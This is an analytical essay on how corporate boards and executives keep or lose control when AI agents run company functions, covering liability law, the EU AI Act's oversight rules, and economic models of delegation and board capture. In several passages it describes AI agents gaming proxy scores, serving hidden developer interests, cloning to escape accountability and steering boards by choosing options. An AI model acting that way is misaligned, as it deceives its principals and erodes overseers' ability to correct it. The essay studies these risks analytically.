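Suppose an ice cream maker hands food safety to AI agents, which read the laboratory results, decide which ones matter and write the board's monthly summary. If the board asked for this system, had someone test it and reads the summaries, it has done far more than the Blue Bell directors allegedly did. The directors might therefore escape liability even if the agents miss most contaminated batches. Mojica reaches that conclusion in a similar example, where an AI monitor at Caremark flags illegal payments only 40 percent of the time.

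Matera explains that directors cannot consciously ignore a warning that never appears, and that holding them liable for a missed risk would turn a rule about bad faith into one about negligence. The board risks liability once it learns that the monitor itself may be failing. For example, the ice cream maker's alerts might fall by half while customer complaints rise, or a health inspector might find bacteria in a plant that the agents had reported as clean. Matera treats such mismatches as warning signs themselves, and a court could infer bad faith if the board did nothing about them.

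Several of these signs come from inspectors, regulators and whistleblowers rather than from the agents' own reporting. A board that also lets agents sort the complaints and answer the regulator loses some of that independent evidence. This weakens the board's control, but it may also make the board easier to defend in a lawsuit, because there is less evidence that it knew of a problem. Matera responds that courts would examine how the board designed and reviewed the system. That examination would expose a board that never asked for a test, but probably not one that commissioned a weak test and believed the result.

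### A stricter standard in Britain

On paper, British law requires more of directors. Under the Companies Act 2006, every company must have at least one director who is a natural person, and section 173 requires each director to exercise independent judgment. Directors may take advice, but they cannot simply let an adviser decide for them. Section 174 requires the care, skill and diligence of a reasonably diligent person in the same role, and more from a director with special knowledge or experience. A director can therefore breach this duty through ordinary negligence, without bad faith.

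Nick Leeson, a Barings Bank trader in Singapore, reported large profits while hiding losses that ruined the bank in 1995. The High Court later disqualified three of the bank's senior executives from serving as company directors. It held that directors may delegate work and trust competent people to a reasonable extent, but must still supervise them and understand the business well enough to do so. An executive who accepted an AI agent's unusually good results without being able to explain them would be in a similar position to the Barings executives.

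The practical difference from Delaware is smaller than these standards suggest, because shareholders who want to sue on a British company's behalf need a court's permission, and few try. In Australia, which has a similar tradition of company law, the chief justice of New South Wales, Andrew Bell, has questioned whether a director can delegate a task to AI at all. Better Boards reports that Bell examined the three main statutory protections for Australian directors, which cover reliance on others, delegation and business judgment. He warned that several protections might not be available once AI has played a prominent part in a board's decision.

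### The EU's rules on human oversight

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems rather than boards, but it comes closer than company law to describing real control. Article 14, in the European Commission's current text, requires that the people overseeing a "high-risk" system be able to understand its abilities and limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output over other evidence. These requirements resemble the four questions about knowing, judging, changing and stopping that separate real control from a mere legal right.

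Developers must build systems that allow such oversight, and the organizations that use them must assign it to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority," in the words of Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. Authority matters because an overseer who understands a system but needs others' approval to stop it has little control. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of the awareness rule, finds that the Act's focus on developers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. A developer can warn managers about over-reliance, but their employer decides how many cases they must review each day.

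Most company strategy falls outside these rules. According to Bundesnetzagentur's *High-risk AI systems*, a system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products or serves listed purposes in eight areas, which include employment, critical infrastructure and essential services. The rules normally don't cover an agent that recommends buying a competitor or leaving a country, but they may well cover one that selects job applicants or one that recommends dismissals, as Luna did at Andon Market. Even then, the rules exist to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and they preserve an executive's control over the company at most as a side effect.

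According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, an AI system used in employment can be high-risk under the European Commission's draft guidelines even when a manager formally makes the final decision, if its output heavily influences which candidates advance or how the company evaluates workers. A company therefore could not escape the Act by having a manager sign whatever the agent proposed. Delaware's rules have no real equivalent to this test.

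The oversight rules do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026 for the listed purposes, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already in use by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The law firm Cooley explains that the exemption works by type and model, so a developer can keep selling an unchanged system after the deadline. It is less clear how the exemption applies to an agent like Skyfall's, which changes its own code and working instructions.

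### Bills on AI managers and AI persons

Several American states are considering, or have passed, laws that would keep AI out of formal company positions. A bill in the Ohio General Assembly would bar AI systems from serving as an officer, director, manager "or similar role" in any company, and would void any such appointment. A 2026 bill in the Missouri House of Representatives uses nearly the same words. Luna, Andon Labs' AI agent, runs a shop and hires staff, so if the Ohio bill became law, a court there might have to decide whether Luna serves in a similar role. Andon Labs could probably avoid the problem by naming a person as manager and leaving Luna's work unchanged.

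Other laws only declare that AI is not a legal person. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists Idaho, North Dakota and Utah as having passed such laws, and reports that Oklahoma's lower house approved a bill 94 to 2. It lists Tennessee's bill as pending, but AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that the governor had already signed it. AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts similar bills in 12 states since 2022 and argues that they close off options too soon. The dispute has limited practical effect for executives, because an agent can set prices and choose suppliers for them without being a legal person.

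Some proposals would instead give AI a larger role in running companies. Heminway (2026), in *Bots as Corporate Directors?*, praises an article by the legal scholar Zhaoyi Li suggesting that an AI agent could effectively fill a human-like decision-making role in corporate governance. Cawley (2026), in *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*, describes a US state's proposal to let AI set up and run an entire business with only one human involved.

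### Companies without human managers

The legal scholar Shawn Bayern proposed in 2014 that a company might not need even one human. His idea uses the limited liability company (LLC), whose members (its owners) can write most of its rules. A person sets up an LLC, signs an operating agreement that binds the company to follow a program's decisions, and then withdraws as its only member. The company can still own property and make contracts, and the program in effect decides what it does.

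Whether this works depends on the state and on how courts read its law. Under a model law that many states have used, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern argued that the operating agreement could override that rule, and critics replied that legislators never meant to allow a permanently ownerless company. A program would also need access to money. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* cites Bayern's point that banks could offer accounts that have no named person or company as holder and are open to anyone who knows the passcode.

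*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, by the law professor Frank Fagan, describes a less dramatic route, in which owners could move routines that no longer need managers into separate companies governed by detailed instructions in a charter or contract. Fagan's example is a newsletter that software writes, sends and charges for. If the record of its owners disappeared, the newsletter would carry on, but nobody would know whom to tax. Fagan also accepts that owners could give big-picture monitoring to machines, which would leave the human manager closer to a trustee who looks after property than to a director who makes business decisions.

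Fagan would apply property law to ownerless software. Software running on a server that only one person or company uses would belong to that user. If it runs in the cloud and nobody can trace its owner, the first party to gain access and take custody could claim it, and the government could offer a bounty if the software was not otherwise worth claiming. The tax authority would then have someone to bill, but ownership might add little control, since the new owner could collect the newsletter's profits without knowing how it chooses its articles.

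A stronger objection to such companies is that the people they harm may not be fully compensated. Claudio Zucca points out that AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so their owners can divide a business among many of them (*Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, Legal Theory Blog, 2026). If a delivery firm put each of its 1,000 robots into its own company with $10,000, a pedestrian who suffered $2 million of harm might recover only $10,000. If all the robots ran on the same model, one defect could also cause accidents across the fleet at once, which would undermine the pooling of risks through insurance.

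Markovic (2026), in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, reports two researchers' warning that such companies could escape accountability by cloning themselves. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue that granting legal personhood to advanced AI would be disastrous, and recommend that natural persons keep control. Putting a human's name on the registration papers would not be enough to meet that recommendation. The one-human business that Cawley describes would satisfy a rule that only required a named human, even if that person had no idea what the company was doing.

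### The moral crumple zone

That human would still be the obvious person to sue. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, except that here the person protects the machine. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a control-room light seemed to show that a valve had closed but showed only that the plant had sent the signal to close it. The operators who relied on the light received much of the blame.

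Some of the new bills could push blame the same way. *What’s in Ohio’s proposal banning AI personhood* (Route Fifty, 2025) quotes the Ohio bill's sponsor, who wants courts to establish that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind." *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that a Kentucky legislator plans a bill to stop people from using AI as a shield from criminal liability. Both legislators have a good reason, because a company should not escape punishment by letting software break the law. But the right person can be hard to identify, because the one nearest to the agent may be a shift supervisor, while someone much higher up decided to give the agent 400 shops and the supervisor ten minutes a day.

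Delaware directors are less likely to end up in this position than the term might suggest. Ignorance usually protects them because an oversight claim requires bad faith. Officers and junior overseers are more exposed, as are executives under laws that punish them for the position they hold. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse, although he had delegated sanitation to others. The fine was only $250. The Court accepted that executives could argue in their defense that they were powerless to prevent the violation. An executive who does so must offer some evidence, but the prosecution must still prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the executive had that power. This makes the law fairer to executives who have lost control to AI agents, although a company president who used the defense would have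 to argue in open court that they did not control the company.

Liability can also help executives keep control. A CFO who is liable for a valuation has a reason to demand time to check it, or to refuse to sign. An AI agent has no such reason to be careful, because it has no savings or career to lose. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, argues more generally that the usual ways of controlling human agents (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) may not work on AI agents that act very quickly and make decisions people cannot interpret. The law therefore puts pressure on the CFO, who needs to understand the valuation well enough to know when to refuse.

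## Why the better-informed party ends up deciding

A chief financial officer who has to sign a valuation must first choose how much time to spend checking it. A full check would take days and, if the AI agent that built the valuation has usually been right, would probably change nothing. Aghion and Tirole's model can be used to work out how much checking is worth her time. They were thinking of human subordinates, but their reasoning only requires that one party has the right to decide and another may know more. The model shows how an executive can gain by handing over most of the decisions, and gives an idea of how much she loses if she has misjudged the agent.

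### The model

An executive can carry out one project or none, and an agent searches for projects on her behalf. There are at least three candidates, which all look alike until someone studies them. Some would be so harmful that neither the executive nor the agent would pick a project at random.

The agent has probability e of learning what every project is worth, and otherwise learns nothing. The executive has probability E of learning it, which she sets by deciding how much time to spend. The burden on her, g(E), rises more steeply the closer she gets to certainty. Her best project would earn her a profit of B. The agent's favorite would earn her αB on average, where α is the congruence between their interests. If α is 0.8, she can expect 80 percent of B when the agent's favorite is chosen.

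There are three possible outcomes:

- With probability E, the executive knows the values and picks her own best project, whatever the agent proposes.
- With probability (1 − E)e, only the agent knows. She approves its proposal, because αB is better than nothing and a blind choice of her own could be a disaster.
- With probability (1 − E)(1 − e), nobody knows, and nothing happens.

Her expected payoff is therefore

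EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E).

The agent has real authority whenever only it knows, which happens with probability (1 − E)e.

How much should she study? If she learns the values, she gets B. If she doesn't, she gets eαB on average, since the agent may or may not have a proposal and its proposal is worth only αB. Each extra bit of knowledge therefore gains her (1 − eα)B, and she should go on studying until the next bit costs that much:

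(1 − eα)B = g′(E),

where g′(E) is the cost of slightly raising E. A more capable agent (higher e) or a more congruent one (higher α) makes the left side smaller, so she studies less.

### A worked example

Suppose B is 100 and the cost of learning is 50E². Her best E is then 1 − eα. The paper uses a more complicated cost function, which makes complete certainty too costly to choose.

Suppose a human division head finds the answer half the time (e = 0.5), and the division head's favorite projects earn the executive 80 percent of her best profit. The executive sets E at 0.6, so she decides in 60 percent of cases and the division head decides in 20 percent. In the remaining 20 percent, the company does nothing. Her payoff is 60 + 16 − 18 = 58.

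Suppose an AI agent for which e and α are both 0.95 replaces the division head. The executive lowers E to about 0.1, and the agent decides 86 percent of the time. She loses most of her control but is far better off, with her payoff rising to about 91. The last two rows of the table show what happens if the agent's congruence is really 0.3.

| Case | Executive decides | Agent decides | Nobody knows | Cost of learning | Her payoff |
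|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human division head | 60.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 18.0 | 58.0 |
| AI agent, congruence 0.95 | 9.8% | 85.7% | 4.5% | 0.5 | 90.7 |
| AI agent, congruence 0.3, but she believes 0.95 | 9.8% | 85.7% | 4.5% | 0.5 | 35.0 |
| AI agent, congruence 0.3, and she knows it | 71.5% | 27.1% | 1.4% | 25.6 | 54.1 |

Better tools for inspecting an agent's work would make only a modest difference. If the executive's cost of learning fell by half, she would raise E only from about 10 to 20 percent, and her payoff would rise by about half a point. She leaves most proposals alone mainly because, as far as she can tell, there is little to find.

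Users quoted in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, describe something similar. They checked more or less depending on the stakes, the time they had, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. One started verifying again after an AI cited an article that did not exist. Others had begun checking less without noticing at the time. The model doesn't account for this unnoticed decline, because its executive always chooses how much to check, but psychologists have other explanations for it.

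### Trusting the wrong agent

An executive who believes that α is 0.95 looks into only about 10 percent of decisions, even if α is really 0.3. Her payoff then falls to about 35. If she had known the true value, she would have looked into far more decisions, and her payoff would have been about 54. In either case, she would have done better with the mediocre division head.

The economists Jensen and Meckling divided the cost of delegation into monitoring the agent, the agent's own safeguards, and whatever the principal still loses because the agent's choices differ from hers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this to software and notes that wider permission to act lowers the monitoring cost but raises the remaining loss. In the example, the misled executive's monitoring cost is the half a point she spends on learning, but she loses about 64.5 points through decisions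 she would not have made or that nobody made.

For routine decisions, an executive would probably soon find out whether the agent's preferences match hers. In one version of Aghion and Tirole's model, only two projects are worth considering, and α is the chance that both parties prefer the same one. She and the agent would both know the projects' values in about nine of every 100 decisions. Over 200 decisions, they would disagree about once if α were 0.95 and about 13 times if it were 0.3. An executive who kept a record of refunds or purchase orders would almost certainly notice the difference.

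Strategic decisions are much rarer. At the same level of checking, an executive whose company considers four acquisitions a year would independently assess one about every two and a half years. Profits would eventually show that something was wrong, but that can take years, and by then there may be many other explanations. Executives can therefore go on misplacing their trust for longest in the decisions where doing so does the most harm.

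*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a partial remedy, a policy that raises or lowers an AI system's authority as evidence arrives. The policy relies mainly on evidence that someone outside the system has validated, and gives less weight to the system's reported confidence. This should work well for purchase orders, but for acquisitions the executive would have to create the evidence deliberately, for example by occasionally paying for a full independent valuation even when the model recommends against the expense.

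### Overload, urgency and several superiors

So far the executive has had one agent and enough time. Aghion and Tirole also examined what happens when she has neither.

The simplest reason is overload. If the executive supervises ten division heads like the one in the example, her effort on each adds to the same total workload, and the best E for each falls from 60 percent to 6 percent. If the division heads' effort stays the same, each then decides 47 percent of the time. With ten of the AI agents instead, she would decide less than 1 percent of the cases. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) treats how many agents one person can reliably oversee, without excessive fatigue or too many errors, as an open research question.

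Aghion and Tirole argue that a boss too busy to interfere gets more initiative from subordinates, because people who expect to be overruled have less reason to look for good projects. They conclude that the best-run organization always gives its managers somewhat too many people to supervise. A boss could instead promise not to interfere, but they note that nobody would believe the promise, whereas overload makes it credible. This benefit disappears if an AI agent works equally hard whether or not anyone overrules it. An executive who takes on a fiftieth such agent gets more output, but having less attention for each one no longer brings extra initiative.

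Urgency discourages checking because waiting means losing sales. Suppose she can start checking only after a proposal arrives, and each day of checking uses up one of the limited number of days the product can sell. Ignoring interest, she should approve at once unless her daily chance of finding the answer, multiplied by that number of days, exceeds α/(1 − α). With a 10 percent daily chance and an α of 0.8, she should check any product that can sell for more than 40 days. With an α of 0.95, the threshold is 190 days. She would therefore check a six-month product from the division head but approve the same product from the AI agent without checking.

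Several superiors together can learn less than one would alone. If two partners share the profit equally, a partner who studies a project puts in all the effort but receives half the gain, and each hopes the other will do the work. With the human division head's figures, a single superior has a 60 percent chance of learning the answer. The chance that at least one partner learns it is 41 percent with two partners and about 34 percent with ten.

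This result depends on how the effort needed to learn more increases. If each person can learn a little with almost no effort but nothing beyond that, however hard they try, adding people helps. If ten directors each had an independent 10 percent chance of spotting the problem, at least one would spot it 65 percent of the time. Part-time directors may be closer to this case, provided that they do not all read the same summary. If superiors have conflicting aims, one may veto what another would approve, or the agent may play them off against each other.

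Good performance measures also shift authority to the agent. Aghion and Tirole cite General Electric in the 1980s, where head office ran the mature businesses through budgets and bonuses and gave them little attention, but stayed closely involved in aircraft engines and medical equipment, where results were harder to measure. Executives may well do the same with AI agents and leave them alone wherever the figures are clear. That could go wrong because, as Kolt explains, a capable agent is likely to meet its measurable goals at the expense of those that are hard to measure. An online shop, for example, could report excellent profits earned by ethically dubious means.

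### Where an AI agent's aims come from

An AI agent may have none of a human manager's private aims, but that doesn't make α equal to 1.

One cause is that nobody can write complete instructions. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare the problem to a contract that cannot cover every situation. The reward developers use to train an agent never captures everything they want, so even though agents optimize, Hadfield and Koh write, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing." An owner who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a shopping site has not said which customers to target or how hard to press them. Agents filled such a gap in the simulated software company that finished with plenty of cash and no customers.

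Good behavior on one task does not guarantee good behavior on another. Hadfield and Koh describe an experiment in which a language model trained to write insecure code also suggested an assassin to a user who was having trouble with a spouse. Congruence can also change over time. According to *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), the danger comes less from rival interests than from dispositions the agent has picked up and from drift in its behavior. According to the same work, a manager can test a human subordinate's understanding in conversation. An AI agent instead needs the reasons behind its task in an explicit form that it can follow and the manager can later inspect.

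*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), by an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models an AI agent that divides a firm's computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorized task. The agent values the firm's profit, but also a "proxy score," such as passing a test without solving the problem the test was supposed to measure. It shifts capacity to the score until the next unit would reduce expected profit by as much as it adds to the score. The owner knows this in advance but cannot stop it, because the owner can't enforce how the agent uses the capacity or reverse a use that has already happened.

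In Pinter's model, owners can pay for verification, but the benefit is smaller than each would expect. If every firm verifies more, useful output rises and firms compete for workers, which raises wages. Useful work by AI then becomes less profitable, so the agents partly return to pursuing their scores. Moving some spending from AI capacity to verification across all firms works better. Pinter also asked leading AI models for plausible parameter values. Their central estimates imply little diversion for now, but this is weak evidence because language models were estimating how far AI agents can be trusted.

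### Pay, monitoring and the right to overrule

Companies usually deal with a manager's private aims by paying for results. In an extension of Aghion and Tirole's model, a large enough bonus makes the manager always recommend the project the boss would have chosen. Kolt explains that this is hard to copy with AI because money doesn't necessarily influence software, which pursues whatever its developers trained it to pursue. Developers could perhaps train an agent to seek its own wealth, but that would create the conflict of interest that bonuses are meant to solve. Bonuses also don't help when the agent's problem is a lack of competence, which it often is.

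Competence is also a problem for Aghion and Tirole's model, which assumes that an agent that has learned nothing admits it. A language model may instead make a confident proposal that the executive cannot tell from an informed one. Approving everything could still be her best policy. With the AI agent's figures, informed proposals earn her 90.25 on average, and 5 percent of proposals are uninformed. The uninformed ones would have to lose about 1,800 each, 18 times the profit on her best project, before she would do better to reject every proposal she had not studied. Few refunds could lose that much, but a merger or a large loan might.

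An agent's work is often hard to monitor because the company hired the agent to do something it can't do itself. Kolt adds that AI agents may take actions that nobody expected, and quotes three legal scholars on the circularity of asking people to monitor systems designed to outperform them. An agent can also create other agents, and it is unclear whether these must report to the executive or only to the agent that made them. In the model, all of this makes learning harder, so the executive checks less than in the example.

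Aghion and Tirole offer two reasons for an executive to give up the right to overrule a human subordinate. A subordinate who knows that the decision is truly his will work harder to get it right, and one who values the freedom may accept lower pay. Neither reason obviously applies to an AI agent. If its effort doesn't depend on its authority, the executive never gains by giving up that right.

But the right may be worth very little to her when the agent is an AI. If she gives it up, she can still make suggestions, but only when the agent has learned nothing. Her payoff with the human division head then falls from 58 to 52.5, assuming that he works no harder. With the AI agent, it falls only from 90.7 to 90.4. If approving the AI agent's projects delayed them enough to reduce profit by 1 percent, the delay would cost her more than the right was worth, and she might sensibly drop the approval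 step.

But if the executive knows that the agent's congruence is only 0.3, her right to overrule it is worth more than 25 points. An executive who values her veto by how often she has used it will give it up too readily, because a veto, like fire insurance, can be worth having even if it has never been used.

### Keeping human managers alert

A CEO usually relies on other people to check what AI recommends. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether an organization should let an employee or an AI make a decision. The AI's choices are closer to what the organization wants, but the employee may discover something useful if given a reason to make the effort. When that effort matters, the organization is more likely to let the employee decide. It may also spend less on making the AI reliable, or even choose a biased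 one.

Miller (2020), in an article for Stanford's business school, describes four ways to divide decisions between people and AI. A "replacement" AI is good enough to decide alone. An "unreliable" AI also decides, but makes enough mistakes that people keep watching it. With an "augmentation" AI, people decide and the AI helps without making them lazy. An "antagonistic" AI makes recommendations the employee dislikes, giving the employee a reason to study the case and argue back.

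Suppose hiring managers prefer applicants who resemble them, and the company trains an AI to remove that bias. If the managers keep the final say, a shortlist they dislike may push them to read every application, though they will use what they learn to defend their favorites. If the AI can overrule them, it removes the bias, but the managers no longer have a reason to read the applications.

A worse AI can help the owner here, while in Aghion and Tirole's model a worse agent always hurts the executive. This is because their executive receives the whole profit, so she already checks as much as is worthwhile for her. A salaried manager who prevents a bad purchase might get only thanks. A company that relies on such managers can therefore expect too little checking, and the shortfall grows as the AI makes fewer mistakes for them to find.

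As AI improves, a company that deliberately runs a less reliable AI also gives up more good decisions to get the same amount of human attention. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) discusses this research and argues that once machines can carry out work cheaply, human effort at verification will determine whether people still add anything. If so, companies will eventually have to pay for checking as a separate job instead of assuming that managers will do it because their names are on the decision.

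Hadfield and Koh describe a model by the economist Zhong for deciding who should have the last word. It ranks each decision-maker by the chance of correcting an existing error divided by the chance of introducing a new one. Whoever has the higher ratio should act later. Suppose a manager corrects 30 percent of the errors she receives and spoils 5 percent of the sound decisions, which gives her a ratio of 6. An AI that corrected 60 percent and spoiled 5 percent would have a ratio of 12, so it should check her work. In 2025, Hadfield and Koh thought the last decision-maker would probably still be human, but they didn't consider this inevitable.

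*Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2025) summarizes the same model as usually favoring AI for the final decision. Zhong's simple rule, though, covers cases where everyone knows the right action and the only risk is carrying it out badly. Paying an invoice fits that description much better than choosing a market does, so the rule gives executives little reason to let AI make the final decision on strategy.

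### Influence without a formal position

An AI could direct a company's strategy without any authority to make decisions. *AI as Strategist* (Gans, 2025) starts from the economist Eric van den Steen's definition of strategy as "the smallest set of choices to optimally guide other choices." If a furniture maker announces that it will sell expensive oak tables, its factory managers, designers and advertisers can work out much of the rest, but they will do so only if they believe the company will stick to the plan. A CEO can make them believe it by controlling the main decisions, while a strategist whom everyone already trusts doesn't need that control.

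Gans concludes that an AI strategist would need the least formal authority in areas with plenty of data, where its analysis is strongest, because managers there would tend to agree with it anyway. He calls the paper a thought experiment, and he assumes from the start that AI is strong on data and weak on judgment. The link between credibility and control doesn't depend on that assumption. A board that checks for lost control by listing the powers it has formally given to AI could find none, even if every department plans around the AI's forecasts. The Hong Kong fund that would not invest without its program's support was in a similar position.

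Gans's framework also reveals a gap in the example with B and α, which treats one decision at a time. In his model, a choice has some value for being right and additional value for fitting the other choices. Suppose an agent has steered the furniture maker toward cheap tables, and the factory, suppliers, shops and advertising all now fit that choice. The CEO correctly thinks that oak tables would be worth 30 more in themselves. If each of the four matches is worth 10, changing only the tables gains 30 and loses 40, so she can't profitably overrule the agent unless she also changes the other four choices. A veto over the next decision may therefore be worth less the more decisions an agent has already made.

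AI agents' errors can also be correlated. If ten human division heads misjudge the market, some will probably be too optimistic and others too pessimistic, whereas ten copies of one AI model may all be wrong in the same direction. Hadfield and Koh make this point about whole economies, where copies of an agent work inside many firms at once. Within a single company, an average congruence of 0.95 could mean either a small loss on most decisions or a rare failure that affects all of them at once.

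### Whose agent, and who tells the board

The executive in the model knows how closely her agent's interests match her own, and the agent works for her alone. Aghion and Tirole take this congruence as given, though they mention that a company could improve it by recruiting, training and setting rules. With an AI agent, the developer does much of that work. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, warn of "shadow principals," such as developers, platforms and advertisers, whose interests an agent may serve alongside those of its user.

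A purchasing agent, for instance, might lean slightly toward suppliers that do business with its developer, and the executive would see a reasonable supplier at a reasonable price. Stocker and Lehr describe users who wrongly believe that they alone control such agents. They also point out that the better an agent serves its user, the more the user trusts it and the more harm it could do later. They expect that companies with the skill and data to build or adapt their own systems will be less exposed than those that buy a standard one.

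In a real company, a CEO is the principal of her AI agents but also an agent of the board. Ferreira and Li model what happens when she can consult an AI privately. Without AI, a CEO who can't solve a problem may ask the directors for help, but asking suggests that she isn't very able, and she could lose her job. In their model, she can solve only half of all problems by herself. If an AI can solve 64 percent of the rest, she needs the board's help with only 18 percent of all problems.

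The board therefore learns less about both the company and its CEO. To encourage her to keep sharing information, the shareholders in the model choose a friendlier board, one that may keep her even when a better replacement is available. She is harder to dismiss but also earns less, so she is no better off. Giving the directors their own AI partly offsets the effect, but reverses it only if AI improves their skills considerably more than the CEO's. Ferreira and Li offer no measurements, and the AI in their model only advises, but the mechanism suggests that a CEO could gain independence from her board while losing control to her agents.

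Two more of the model's assumptions matter for agents that act by themselves. In the basic version, the executive can overrule a proposal before anything happens, and the only effort required is learning enough to do so. Aghion and Tirole show that when the agent acts first, the executive will intervene only if the project is bad enough to justify the trouble of stopping it. The model also assumes that learning about a proposal always takes her the same effort, but an executive who has looked into only one acquisition in ten for several years may no longer be good at evaluating them.

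An executive who knows nothing about a proposal can still use her authority in one way. Aghion and Tirole point out that if some projects would cause her a real loss, she can refuse to approve anything until the agent shows that its proposal isn't one of them. Before signing for a loan, for example, a board could demand proof that the company would survive a 40 percent fall in sales. This only works with hard information, which the board can verify for itself. If the sales history, forecast and stress test all come from the agent proposing the loan, the board is still relying on the agent to tell it whether the company would survive. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) makes the related point that a decision-support AI that chooses the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even while managers give final approval.

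## How those who prepare the information can steer a board

A board that judges a loan only by figures from the AI agent proposing it depends on the agent it is supposed to supervise. Boards have the same problem with human managers, where it is called managerial capture. Economists studied it long before AI agents existed, mostly by looking at how chief executives keep their jobs and raise their own pay.

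### How managers capture boards

A CEO can get a weaker board by doing well. *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 1998) models the choice of new directors as a negotiation between the CEO and the current directors. Her bargaining power depends on how able she seems compared with possible replacements. The working-paper version adds that this estimate changes with the company's results. After several good years, the board would rather give way on who fills a vacant seat than risk losing her, so supervision weakens even if no one hides anything from the board.

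In *Co-opted Boards*, Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014) tested whether directors go easier on a CEO who was in office when they were appointed. In their data on American listed companies from 1996 to 2010, 47 percent of the average board had joined after the CEO took over. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, the link between poor results and the CEO's dismissal was about two-thirds weaker. CEO pay was also higher, but not more closely tied to results. Independent directors who had joined under the sitting CEO behaved much as if they were not independent, so the usual definition of an independent director explained little.

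The main reply follows from Hermalin and Weisbach's own model. If good CEOs earn lenient boards, a lenient board may be a sign of a good CEO and do little harm. Coles and colleagues tried to rule this out using stock exchange rules from 2002 that required a majority of independent directors. Some companies had to appoint new directors to comply, so the share of directors who had joined under the CEO rose for a reason unrelated to her success. The results largely held. One weakness is that the study counts every CEO who left before age 60 as dismissed, including any who left for a better job.

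Directors also have personal reasons to stay on good terms with the CEO. Bebchuk and Fried (2003), in *Executive Compensation as an Agency Problem*, point out that shareholders usually vote on a single list of candidates proposed by management. The 200 largest American companies paid directors an average of $152,626 in 2001, and a director who wants to stay on the list gains little by arguing about the CEO's pay. Directors are also short of time and rely on figures from the personnel department and pay consultants, who have reasons to please the CEO. Bebchuk and Fried argue that the outrage high pay would cause partly limits it, so managers try to disguise generous pay, and a consultant's report can help them do it.

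Bebchuk and Fried cite studies in which CEOs who also chaired the board earned 20 to 40 percent more. Companies whose shareholders had formally criticized executive pay cut CEO pay by an average of $2.7 million over the next two years. The economists Hall and Murphy replied that the theory that powerful CEOs can raise their own pay cannot explain why pay soared in the 1990s, when they believe CEOs were losing power. Bebchuk and Fried doubt this, because takeover defenses grew stronger, and add that rising share prices made high pay easier to justify. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Executive Compensation* (2019) later challenged the theory and its evidence. Whoever is right about pay, a director with no other source of figures can't tell whether a comparison is fair or was chosen to support a conclusion.

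Stricter supervision can leave a board knowing less. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005) models a board that both advises the CEO and monitors her, and does both better when she shares what she knows. But information that improves the directors' advice about a new market also shows them the company's other options, making it easier for them to impose a project she dislikes. If the board is too independent, she withholds that information. Shareholders may then do better with a friendlier board, because she will tell it more if it interferes less.

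This result depends on the CEO valuing control for its own sake. Adams and Ferreira also assume that the board cannot punish her for withholding information, since part-time directors may not know what they need. They suggest that a two-tier system, in which one board advises and another monitors, would remove the CEO's reason to withhold information.

### Choosing the options

Someone with no career to protect can still steer a board through agenda control, the power to decide which options come to a vote. For example, the nine directors of a furniture maker might disagree about what to do next.

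| Directors | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | Build a factory | Buy a rival | Sell online |
| Three | Buy a rival | Sell online | Build a factory |
| Three | Sell online | Build a factory | Buy a rival |

In votes between two options, the board prefers the factory to buying the rival, buying the rival to online sales, and online sales to the factory, each by six votes to three. The person who chooses the pair can therefore get any of the three results. If she wants the factory, she can pair it with buying the rival and leave out online sales, perhaps explaining truthfully that the figures for online sales are incomplete. She can do this without putting any incorrect numbers in the board papers.

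Directors' preferences seldom form such a circle, but a manager who presents only one proposal can steer the board without one. Suppose the directors all think a new warehouse should cost $10 million, and they dislike spending too much as strongly as spending too little. A manager who wants a more expensive one proposes $19 million or nothing. The proposal is $9 million away from what they want and doing nothing is $10 million away, so they approve it. The Israeli boards in Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach's study almost always saw a single option, so they could be steered this way.

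### What carries over to AI agents

Bebchuk and Fried's mechanism doesn't apply to an AI agent itself, because the agent has no pay to disguise and doesn't need a CEO's goodwill to keep its place. Adams and Ferreira's may even work in the board's favor, because an agent that doesn't mind being overruled has no reason to withhold information from a strict board. Hermalin and Weisbach's mechanism is harder to avoid because it depends on the board's opinion of the manager rather than on the manager's ambition. If an agent has outperformed every alternative for three years, directors will probably look less closely at its fourth annual plan.

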